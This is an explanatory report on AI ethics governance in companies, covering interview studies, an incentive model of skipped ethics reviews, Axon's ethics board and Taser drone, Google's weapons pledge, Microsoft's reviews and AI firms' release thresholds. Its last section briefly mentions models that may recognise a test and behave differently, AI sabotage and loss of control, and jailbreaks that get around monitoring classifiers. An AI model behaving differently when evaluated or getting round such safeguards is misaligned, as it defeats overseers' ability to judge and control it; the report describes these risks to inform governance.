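| Viganò and colleagues | 11, plus a workshop of 13 | A target list and a public call | Five problem areas, with money the most frequent |

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly agreeable. But product managers controlled the time and money, and company leaders set launch dates to impress investors. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when changing direction was expensive and the launch was close. Reviews went better when the ethics worker joined while the product was still an idea.

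Performance metrics also discouraged teams from using the frameworks. Some teams feared that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate or reduce revenue, though one ethics worker said this had not happened in practice. A doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that harmful content would cost the company more money than limiting it would, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who received fairness tools were willing to meet a threshold, but their company had not set one. When they asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, often nobody could tell them.

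Ethics workers had no formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking. One intern had three bosses in three months. Raising a concern could also damage a career. One worker left a company after realising that he might have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if the team's bosses objected. This risk was often greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

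Rakova and colleagues found much the same a few years earlier. Eleven of their 26 interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Some got managers to listen by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem, but this works only while managers think a journalist might investigate.

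The financial organisations had done more than most to promote their principles, and two-thirds of them ran training. Seven of the eleven components that emerged from the interviews are familiar from research on ordinary codes of conduct: communication, management support, training, an ethics office, a reporting channel, enforcement and measurement. The other four are technical procedures, adequate data systems, a suitable organisational structure and the involvement of several disciplines.

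Few of these organisations had built the parts of a framework that would affect a manager's choices. About a quarter used audits. Only three of the 49 people said their employer measured whether staff followed the principles, and none knew of a reward for following them. Staff who suspected deliberate wrongdoing could call a whistleblower line, but they knew of no formal way to report an honest mistake, such as a model that turned out to be unfair. This is a serious omission because honest mistakes are probably the more common problem with AI, and it would be cheap to fix.

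Companies in Switzerland often had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated how long it would take. Legal, IT and digital responsibility departments shared the work, with little involvement from senior managers. One interviewee said that a business manager who badly wanted a project might look for "ways to circumvent such checks". Viganò and colleagues ranked the problem areas by how much control an organisation has over each. It has the least control over regulation and the most over its own structure, which includes who is responsible, who holds the budget and what procedures apply. A company can fix much of what its ethics staff complain about without waiting for a new law.

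These problems appear to persist in later research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from a six-year period and found that practitioners still had limited training, uneven support from their organisations and a lack of tools suited to their daily work. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations with public principles and established governance structures. In each, the people overseeing ethics had less influence on strategic decisions than their visibility suggested, particularly under competitive pressure.

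### What interviews can show about causes

These interviews are good evidence about where a concern gets lost between the person who raises it and the person who could act on it. They are also evidence against the idea that product teams are hostile to ethics. More persuasion won't help much if teams already agree but run out of time.

The interviews are weaker evidence that launch dates or bonuses cause the neglect. Most of the people interviewed already worked on AI ethics, and many were referred by other interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined had signed non-disclosure agreements. An ethics worker may also blame a deadline for the loss of a recommendation that the product manager may have thought was wrong. The studies share these biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

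None of these studies compared similar teams with and without a particular rule to see how many products changed. In the research on financial organisations, a component counted as "important" if more than half of the interviewees discussed it. A bank could have every component rated important in this way and train all its staff without ever changing a model.

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Firms under the same pressure adopted policies without following them, but in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some did this deliberately and others drifted into it. An unused framework is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and anyone trying to revive one should find out whether the neglect was deliberate before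 accusing anybody.

A large company could settle much of the question about causes by introducing a compulsory review in a randomly chosen half of its product teams, then in the other half six months later. Comparing how many products each half changed or dropped during those six months would give better evidence than more interviews would.

### A manager's choice, in numbers

Suppose a product manager has until the end of the quarter to launch software that ranks loan applications. An optional ethics review would take three weeks and make the launch late, so the manager has an incentive to skip it.

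The manager earns a $20,000 bonus if the software launches on time. There is a 5% chance that the software has a serious fault, which the review would catch. If the company launches the software with the fault, the fault is discovered a year later. By then the manager may have changed teams, so there is only a 20% chance that anyone blames him or her. If blamed, the manager would lose a promotion worth $100,000.

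Skipping the review costs the manager 0.05 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $1,000 on average, while doing it costs the manager $20,000. For the company, a three-week delay loses $150,000 in sales, while a 5% chance of a serious fault that would cost $6 million amounts to an average loss of $300,000. The company would gain from the review, but it has given the manager a strong reason to skip it.

The company could change its rules in several ways:

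| Rule | Manager's average cost of skipping the review | Manager's cost of doing it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review is optional | $1,000 | $20,000 | Skip |
| The manager always gets the blame for a fault | $5,000 | $20,000 | Skip |
| The manager repays the bonus if a fault appears | $2,000 | $20,000 | Skip |
| Release metric: an unreviewed launch counts as late | $21,000 | $20,000 | Review |
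| Bonus rule: a review moves the deadline by three weeks | $1,000 | $0 | Review |
| Gate: nobody can launch without a review | Cannot launch | $20,000, or $0 if the review starts three weeks earlier | Review |

Making sure that someone is blamed for a fault raises the manager's cost of skipping fivefold, but the manager still skips. The Australian defence department's Accountable Officer role would have the same weakness if all the officer's other incentives favoured speed. Taking back the bonus after a fault wouldn't change the manager's decision either, because a fault is unlikely. If the company relied only on a penalty for faults, it would have to charge the manager $380,000 for each one, 19 times the bonus, to change that decision.

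The last three rules work because their effect is certain and comes on launch day. Moving the deadline is probably the easiest to introduce, since it punishes nobody and its only drawback is a delay the company ought to accept anyway. The gate also encourages managers to book the review early, as the ethics workers had asked, because they cannot avoid it.

Managers should not rate the risk of their own software, because they can avoid the gate by giving it a low score, as Australian project teams could have done to avoid the assurance plan. Somebody else should do the rating. A few of the people who spoke to Ali and colleagues worked at companies with a stricter arrangement, which they mostly liked. Every product had an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use".

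Real managers do not make this calculation, and many care about the people their product affects. But the example shows how a company of well-meaning staff can still skip most of its reviews. Programme managers at the Pentagon, where leaders measure AI projects by speed, may face a similar choice.

If the delay in this example cost the company $500,000 instead of $150,000, the company as well as the manager would save money by skipping the review, even if the applicants it wrongly turned down lost far more. An internal bonus rule would then be unlikely to last, so pressure to do the review would have to come from a customer, a court or a regulator.

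### Why medical ethics is easier to enforce

Doctors also work under pressure of time and money, yet their ethical rules have more force than a software company's principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, used the comparison to warn against celebrating the agreement among AI frameworks. Their principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. But medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

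- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a doctor must with a patient. A developer works for an employer, and the person whom the software judges may not even be a customer.
- **A professional history with shared norms.** Doctors have a long tradition of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
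- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have established procedures for matters such as consent. Developers have few methods that anybody has shown to work.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A medical board can take away a doctor's licence. A developer who loses a job over an unethical system can take another the next week.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes the argument and describes how the first of these affects the wording of frameworks. Doctors who disagree can fall back on the interests of the patient. AI has no equivalent of the patient, so drafters make its principles more abstract as they try to accommodate every point of view. A bank and a rejected borrower can both sign up to "fairness" because the word commits neither of them to anything.

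Medicine may deserve a little less credit. Hospitals were one of the original examples of decoupling, even though in 1977 they already had patients, traditions and licensing boards. Those advantages can make doctors answer for misconduct without making hospitals check whether their policies work.

Research on human subjects is a better comparison than the treatment of patients, and a more hopeful one. Researchers want knowledge and subjects want to stay safe, so they do not share an aim as doctors and patients do. American law still made the researchers' ethical principles enforceable, by requiring approval from a review board and putting federal funding at risk. This method depends on controlling something the other side needs, however, and a large AI company does not depend on research grants. A defence ministry has more of this power, because a contractor may have few other customers.

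Mittelstadt's argument applies more strongly to a technology company than to the military officer who decides whether to use its product. Armed forces are closer to medicine than software companies are, because officers have a long professional tradition and legal duties in war, and courts can punish them. But those duties do not extend to the supplier's engineers, who make many of the important choices, and civilians in a war zone have much less power to complain than patients do.

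Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2019. Canada's scoring system and the Pentagon's toolkit are more practical than a list of principles, and the European Union and New York City have passed laws with penalties. But there is still little evidence that the new methods make a finished system safer or fairer, so they are hardly "proven". Developers also still have no general duty to put the people affected by their systems first. On balance, Mittelstadt was right that principles alone are not enough. Accountability is the gap that legislators and large buyers can most readily fill, and the history of research ethics suggests that they can do so before the other gaps close.

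### The case for starting with a voluntary framework

A framework that nobody has to follow can still help an organization prepare for compulsory rules with little effort. It can teach staff the terms and give them practice, both of which they need before they can apply a compulsory rule well. It can also help people inside the organization argue for such a rule, which leaders rarely impose until somebody inside has argued for it.

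Some evidence suggests that a framework spreads its vocabulary among staff. Singapore's financial regulator published AI principles that were not formal regulation, and several banks adopted them. An executive there said that even junior business staff now knew of the principles, though they did not always know what the terms meant. This is a modest gain, but a bank should find it easier to introduce a rule about explainability if its staff have already heard of the concept.

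The evidence on skills is mostly indirect. One executive at a financial organisation said that putting a few people through machine learning training had greatly improved discussions of ethics. Interviewees also told Ali and colleagues that a checklist would not fix a product by itself but could alert an expert reviewer, who would then have a longer conversation with the team. A company needs such reviewers before it can make reviews compulsory. Otherwise, every product will wait in a queue, and managers will soon demand exemptions.

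Voluntary work has been the most successful way to win allies. Rakova and colleagues describe several cases in which an employer set up a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models awaiting release. A few determined employees persuaded their leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get funding and set up regular reviews. The software company that eventually blocked releases over accessibility problems had also begun with reviews that teams could ignore.

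These successes may be unusual. Rakova and colleagues looked for people whose work directly affected products, so volunteers who got nowhere were less likely to be in the sample. Some volunteers risked their careers, a few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations before the study ended. An employer that relies on volunteers may lose the people it will need to run a compulsory system.

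Supporters of gradual change can point to privacy, where companies went from general principles to specialist staff and regular procedures. Rakova and colleagues cite research which found that vague privacy rules gave in-house experts more influence, because companies needed somebody to interpret them. But those companies were responding to laws as well as public opinion, so the precedent supports a broad law with details to follow more than it supports a framework with no legal force.

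A stronger argument for waiting is that early rules can be bad. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by the team that conducted the technology company interviews, calls for regulation and better protection for whistleblowers, but warns against a single rule for everyone. For instance, a law that made every platform collect data on its users' race or sex could itself do harm. A voluntary trial lets an organisation discover such problems while it can still change the rule easily.

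Waiting also has a drawback, because a company can cite its voluntary framework as a reason not to regulate it. An organisation that intends its framework as a first step towards binding rules could show this by giving volunteers paid hours, recording every problem they find, and agreeing in advance that any check that uncovers serious faults in three products becomes a condition of release for the rest.

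## Company advisory boards and review offices: what they could stop

A company that wants more than a voluntary checklist can appoint people to judge its products. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, recruited a board of outsiders. Google announced an outside council and published a list of AI uses it would refuse. Microsoft wrote an internal standard and had its own staff review the riskiest uses. Each company has since given up a product, a contract or part of its business with a customer on ethical grounds. But executives always kept the final decision, and pressure from staff or the press often influenced them more than the formal review did.

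### Axon's outside board

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that the board's purpose was "not to formally approve particular products". Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who chaired the board, said in Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018) that he would have been surprised if Axon had given the board any power to block a product.

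Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them, and the board later proposed and ratified others. By mid-2019 it had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited had refused to join. More than 40 advocacy groups wrote to urge the board to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical in all cases, and to listen above all to people from heavily policed communities.

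Members of Axon's advisory board could earn up to $15,000 a year, little enough that most could probably afford to resign. Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with them before launch, describe the data behind each model and list every input an algorithm used. The board reported that Axon had never refused it information, although members once learned about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. The board lacked the time and expertise to examine everything Axon sold.

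Members of Axon's advisory board signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which let them speak freely about a product once it was public but not about one that Axon abandoned. Outsiders can't count the products that the board persuaded Axon to drop, so the board's public record may understate its influence.

### The 2019 advice on face recognition

Axon's advisory board considered three uses of face recognition on body cameras as test cases: identifying a driver who has forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for any use on body cameras. It asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces against a database, whether on the cameras or in the online service where police store their footage.

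Axon mostly agreed to the board's recommendation. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced that the company would follow it, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). But the board had asked Axon to stop development, and Axon committed only to not selling face matching on body cameras "at this time", as quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

The board was probably not the main reason. Smith had already said in 2018 that the technology was too inaccurate for operational decisions (Biometric Update, *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*). Axon told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product. Such a product might also have been hard to sell, because San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face surveillance a month before Axon's decision, and a California bill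 would have kept the technology off police body cameras.

The board turned the chief executive's doubts into a public commitment with stated reasons, which journalists could ask about if Axon changed course. A better test of the board's influence is a tool for collecting social media data, because Axon had actually built that one. Former members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the company withdrew the tool under their influence, and that it had rejected their advice on other occasions.

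### The Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for a police drone armed with a Taser, which officers would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a small pilot study. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a pilot would need and began writing a public report.

Then a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, on 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to trigger them. The board had never considered that use. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public, as Axon's operating principles required. On 6 June, nine of the twelve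 members resigned, and Axon paused the project the same day.

Axon went further than the pilot that the board had voted against, but the resignations and the publicity around them stopped the project within hours. Resignation is still a weak substitute for a veto, because a board can use it only once. Axon's written promise to consult the board also gave little protection, since the only consequence when Smith ignored it was the members' departure.

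Smith said in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) that he went public to start a conversation about a possible way to save lives, and that he regretted that members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon had time to ask the board first, because even on its own best timeline it would not have a drone ready for a couple of years. Friedman's argument is stronger, because a two-week consultation would have added almost no time to two years of development.

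Despite the pause, Axon said in 2023 that it was still exploring armed drones in research and development, though it had not shipped any. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The Markup found that the old board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website by then.

Axon had also set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council is independent and gives its views on a limited number of early-stage products each year. An Axon executive vice president led it in 2023. Its members include former prisoners and a woman who lost her son to gun violence, so its membership is closer than the old board's to what the advocacy groups had wanted. But a company that picks a few products for review can leave out the most contentious ones. A foundation that owned Axon shares complained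 that Smith still hadn't committed to following the council's advice.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers wore the cameras in daylight. The software compared the faces they recorded with two watch lists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. One list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other added 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Trained reviewers examined any matches later, and officers on patrol did not learn of them.

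In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a launch. Axon's 2019 commitment was about selling the technology, so a trial did not clearly break it. But the people walking past the cameras had their faces scanned whether Axon called it research or a product, so a rule meant to protect them should apply from the first use on the public.

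The 2019 report had set conditions that Axon should meet before reconsidering the technology, and others that any such product should satisfy. Axon had met them only in part, at least on the public evidence:

| The board's condition in 2019 | Position at the start of the trial |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Axon called the technology "significantly more accurate"; Friedman asked it to disclose its tests |
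| Equal performance across races, genders and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can hurt accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits before development | The trial was meant to gather some |
| An open, democratic decision by the community | The police oversight commission had reviewed the trial in September; the public heard about it in December |

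Some of the trial's safeguards fit the board's thinking. The lists were limited to people whom police considered dangerous or wanted for serious offences, and nobody could be stopped on the spot because of a false match. Smith also promised a "very low tolerance for misidentification" but gave no figure, and a company could use that phrase for very different error rates. Suppose 50 cameras each record 200 new faces a day, or 10,000 in all. Software that wrongly matches one face in 1,000 would flag ten innocent people a day, while an error rate of one in 100,000 would mean one every ten days.

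Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new council but did not disclose whether the council supported the trial. The strongest challenge came from outside the company, from Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. She received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and objected that the police had gone ahead without her approval. The police answered that they did not need it for a trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The trial went ahead despite the disagreement. McLeod was in a weak position to stop it because it was unclear whether the law required her approval.

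In April 2026, it emerged that the face recognition software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a "critical fault" had prevented any matching for a week and that the police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January. The police records also raised privacy concerns, including wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared, as summarised in Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). McLeod was still reviewing the project, and the chair of the police commission expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

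Axon itself decided to resume work on face recognition, and no public evidence suggests that an ethics review prompted the decision. The company had continued laboratory research since 2019, saw demand from the police and believed that the technology had improved. Those may be good reasons to reconsider, since the old board had planned to do so as the technology got better. But by 2025 the people who had set the conditions had left, and Axon alone judged whether it had met them.

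### Google's pledge and its nine-day council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting its contract expire and publishing its AI Principles that June. In a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and uses that violated international law or human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

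In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a much larger contract, JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The second reason makes it hard to know how much the pledge mattered, because a company that expects to lose a bid may prefer to say it is withdrawing on principle.

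Google's pledge restricted certain uses but did not bar the military as a customer. It covered weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. A general cloud service stores payroll records as well as targeting data, so injuring people is not its principal purpose. In 2022 Google accepted a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

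While it lasted, Google's weapons pledge gave employees something to quote when they objected to a project, and gave managers a reason to turn down an obvious weapons contract before spending money on a bid. But outsiders could not enforce it. Google decided what counted as a weapon, and if it decided wrongly, the likely consequences were bad publicity and another staff protest.

In 2019, Google tried to add outside advice to its internal reviews. On 26 March, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a council of eight members chosen by Google. One of them, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, later described the plans for the first meeting in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019). The council would spend a whole day, at least a quarter of the total time Google expected from its members, looking for weaknesses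 in a proposed policy on face recognition.

The meeting never took place. Within a week, Time reported, one member had declined the invitation and Google employees had started a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The employees opposed her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

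Staff pressure, which had helped produce the AI Principles a year earlier, helped end the council before it could advise on anything. The employees had a legitimate concern about who would advise Google on fairness, but the immediate result was that Google lost a day of outside criticism of its face recognition policy. Google could have avoided some of the trouble by first publishing the selection criteria and inviting staff and outside groups to nominate people.

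Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Employees objecting to a targeting system could previously point out that it was a weapon. They now have to argue that the oversight is not "appropriate", which is much harder to prove.

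Google's executives made the change without needing a vote or consent from anyone outside the company. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained it in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not mention the abandoned promises. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a response from the American privacy group EPIC, called the new language vague.

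There is a serious case for working with democratic armed forces, because if Google refuses, a less careful supplier may win the contract and soldiers may get worse equipment. This is an argument for replacing a broad ban with a narrower one. Google could have allowed military work in general but still refused, for example, to build weapons that choose their own targets. Instead, it chose a standard under which almost any contract can qualify.

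In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, with similar awards to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Google might have taken that contract under its old principles, since it already had other military business. But it no longer had a published list of uses it would not pursue, which an employee or journalist could have compared with the work.

### Microsoft's standard and its withdrawal of emotion recognition

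Microsoft's internal Office of Responsible AI reviews "sensitive uses" of AI, which are those that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Project teams must report such uses to the office, and the company applies extra requirements to systems that the review picks out. The duty to report is a written rule, whereas ethics workers elsewhere have described depending on personal relationships to get a hearing.

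In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page set of requirements for AI products, which had taken two years to prepare. At the same time, it announced that its face analysis service would stop guessing people's emotions, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. These features became unavailable to new customers that week, and existing customers were to lose them within a year, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (2022).

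In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft gave its reasons for retiring emotion recognition: experts do not agree on what an "emotion" is, a facial expression does not reveal the same feeling across different people, regions and situations, and the technology raised concerns about privacy and misuse. The company's standard also includes a "fit for purpose" goal, which requires teams to assess whether a system can validly do what it is meant to do. BetaNews' *Microsoft to retire some facial recognition technology* quotes the company as saying that this goal and the sensitive-uses review now guide its decisions on such systems. A product can fail such a requirement in a way that more training data will not fix, for example if it is meant to detect sadness and nobody can reliably infer sadness from a frown.

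This decision owes more to an internal review than any other decision at these companies does. Outside researchers supplied much of the criticism, and Microsoft acknowledged some of it. But the company acted after its staff had worked through the evidence with them in a two-year process, not in a hurry after a scandal. Because of the review, a scientific objection led to a change that customers would notice.

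Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, by academics who study the technology, warned that Microsoft was ending only customers' open-ended access to the features for use in their own software. The company kept the option of using the features in controlled ways to help disabled people, for instance in Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind users. That exception is defensible, but the features were probably a small part of Microsoft's cloud business, so the decision doesn't show whether the review could have stopped a major source of revenue.

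Microsoft restricted face recognition rather than banning it. Customers must apply for access and explain how they will use it, which Fortune (2022) reported as "an additional layer of scrutiny". At the time, Uber used the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts. According to IT Business Edge, the sensitive-uses review led to similar controls on a tool that creates synthetic voices, which could help people with disabilities or be used to deceive people on the telephone.

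### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's internal process was much less good at finding out what an existing customer was doing. In May 2025, after months of press reports and staff protests about the war in Gaza, the company announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people there. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers.

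On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft ordered a new review by an outside law firm. Current and former employees protested at its headquarters, and some held a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved.

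On 25 September Brad Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, and Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith credited the newspaper, saying its sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its commitments to customer privacy.

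The Guardian's article was the main cause of Microsoft's decision. The earlier review had not led the company to cut anything off, but within two months of the article it found grounds to act. Staff protests probably made delay harder, though employees had been protesting for more than a year without getting this result. The second review confirmed enough of the facts for Microsoft to defend its decision, and the terms of service gave the company the right to act.

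Microsoft's sensitive-uses review was poorly suited to catching this case because it is designed for teams that know they are building or selling something risky. Cloud storage is an ordinary product, and a salesperson may not know whether a customer will use it to store tax records or intercepted phone calls. Microsoft could require a review when a military or intelligence customer asks for an unusually large amount of storage or for engineers to help design a custom system, without having to read the customer's files.

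The action was also narrow, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article. Even so, Microsoft could switch off the services because it hosted them, while Axon's board never had comparable control over the drone.

### Why the companies keep the final decision

The argument for leaving final decisions to executives is partly practical. They answer to shareholders, customers and courts for what the company sells, while an outside adviser can resign. Axon's board normally met twice a year, too seldom to approve every product. Microsoft has to protect its customers' confidential information, which limits what it can show outsiders.

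The other part of the case is about legitimacy. Nobody elected the board's members to decide what equipment the police may have, and the board itself accepted that it did not represent every community its advice affected. Four of the twelve members supported Axon's pilot, and reasonable people can disagree about a device that might replace gunfire. Axon estimated that officers could have used an armed drone in place of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis behind that figure, but if the true number were even a tenth as large, blocking the drone would do serious harm.

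Axon's executives are also unelected, and they profit from the sale. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop" because commercial pressure can easily override advice that isn't legally binding. The companies' arguments are good reasons not to give a part-time board control over everything, but much weaker reasons to let the executive who wants to launch a product overrule the people who object to it.

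### From advice to a veto

The four bodies differed in who chose them and what they saw, but none of them had a veto that was safe from the company's leaders:

| Body | Who appointed it | What it saw | Could it block a product? | What happened when it objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon, later with the board's own nominees | Selected AI products, often before launch | No | Axon held back face recognition, but bypassed the board over the drone |
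| Axon's advisory council, from 2022 | Axon | A few early-stage products a year | No | No public objection known |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | Nothing; it never met | No | It never had the chance |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Microsoft | Projects that teams report as sensitive | It can set requirements, but the company's leaders can change the rules | Microsoft restricted face recognition and synthetic voices |

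A company can launch a product even if its advisers object, or if they say nothing because they are ill, busy or badly informed. A reviewer has a veto when the launch requires their signature, because the company then has to wait until they sign.

A veto also needs a rule for when it applies, one that the product's supporters cannot avoid. Axon could call its face recognition trial "research", and Microsoft's storage sale did not look like a sensitive use. The rule should cover pilots and major changes in use as well as launches, and the product team should not decide whether it applies, just as it should not decide risk ratings.

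A company can give its ethics board a veto without giving up all final control. Axon could have adopted this rule in 2019: "Axon will not use face matching on members of the public, in a trial or a product, until the ethics board confirms in writing that the software meets the error limits published in advance for every racial group and gender. If the board refuses, only a majority of Axon's directors may overrule it, and they must publish their reasons 30 days before the first use."

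Under that rule, the ethics board could have delayed the Edmonton trial but not permanently banned it. Axon's directors would have had to take responsibility for overruling the board, and Edmonton's residents and the privacy commissioner would have had a month to respond. Axon would also have needed to keep the board, because the rule forbids the trial until somebody signs. The same directors could still have repealed the rule if it was only an internal policy. To prevent that, Axon would have had to promise it to someone outside the company, such as a police force that could refuse to pay if Axon broke it.

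## Release thresholds at AI companies and who checks them

Several AI companies have promised, as Axon never did, to state in advance how dangerous a product can become before they add safeguards or hold it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these release policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own. Anthropic's policy led it to launch a model with stronger safeguards in May 2025. In February 2026 the company dropped its general promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. It delayed training a new model that November, apparently without any written rule requiring it to.

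### From a test to a decision

A release policy has four parts: a capability test, a threshold, a set of safeguards and a person who decides. Suppose a company fears that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It recruits 40 people with science degrees and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Half use the model and half use an ordinary search engine. Under the policy, if the people with the model do more than twice as well as the others, the company must add filters that block dangerous answers and guard the model's weights more closely. An executive then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

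A weakness in any part can let a dangerous model through. Tests may miss some of what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Someone also has to decide how much help counts as significant under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

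Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table uses the versions listed in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
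|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Capability threshold | "High" or "Critical" capability | Critical capability level |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
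| If rivals are less careful | No general duty to delay | May relax its requirements, after saying so publicly | May not adopt every measure |

All three companies leave the decision to their own people. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approves releases with the chief executive. The two need further approval only if they rely largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must then both agree.

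### The safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with protections it had not used before, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. The model's system card, a safety report published with it, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%.

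Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards protect against misuse and theft of its models. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations, block dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights.

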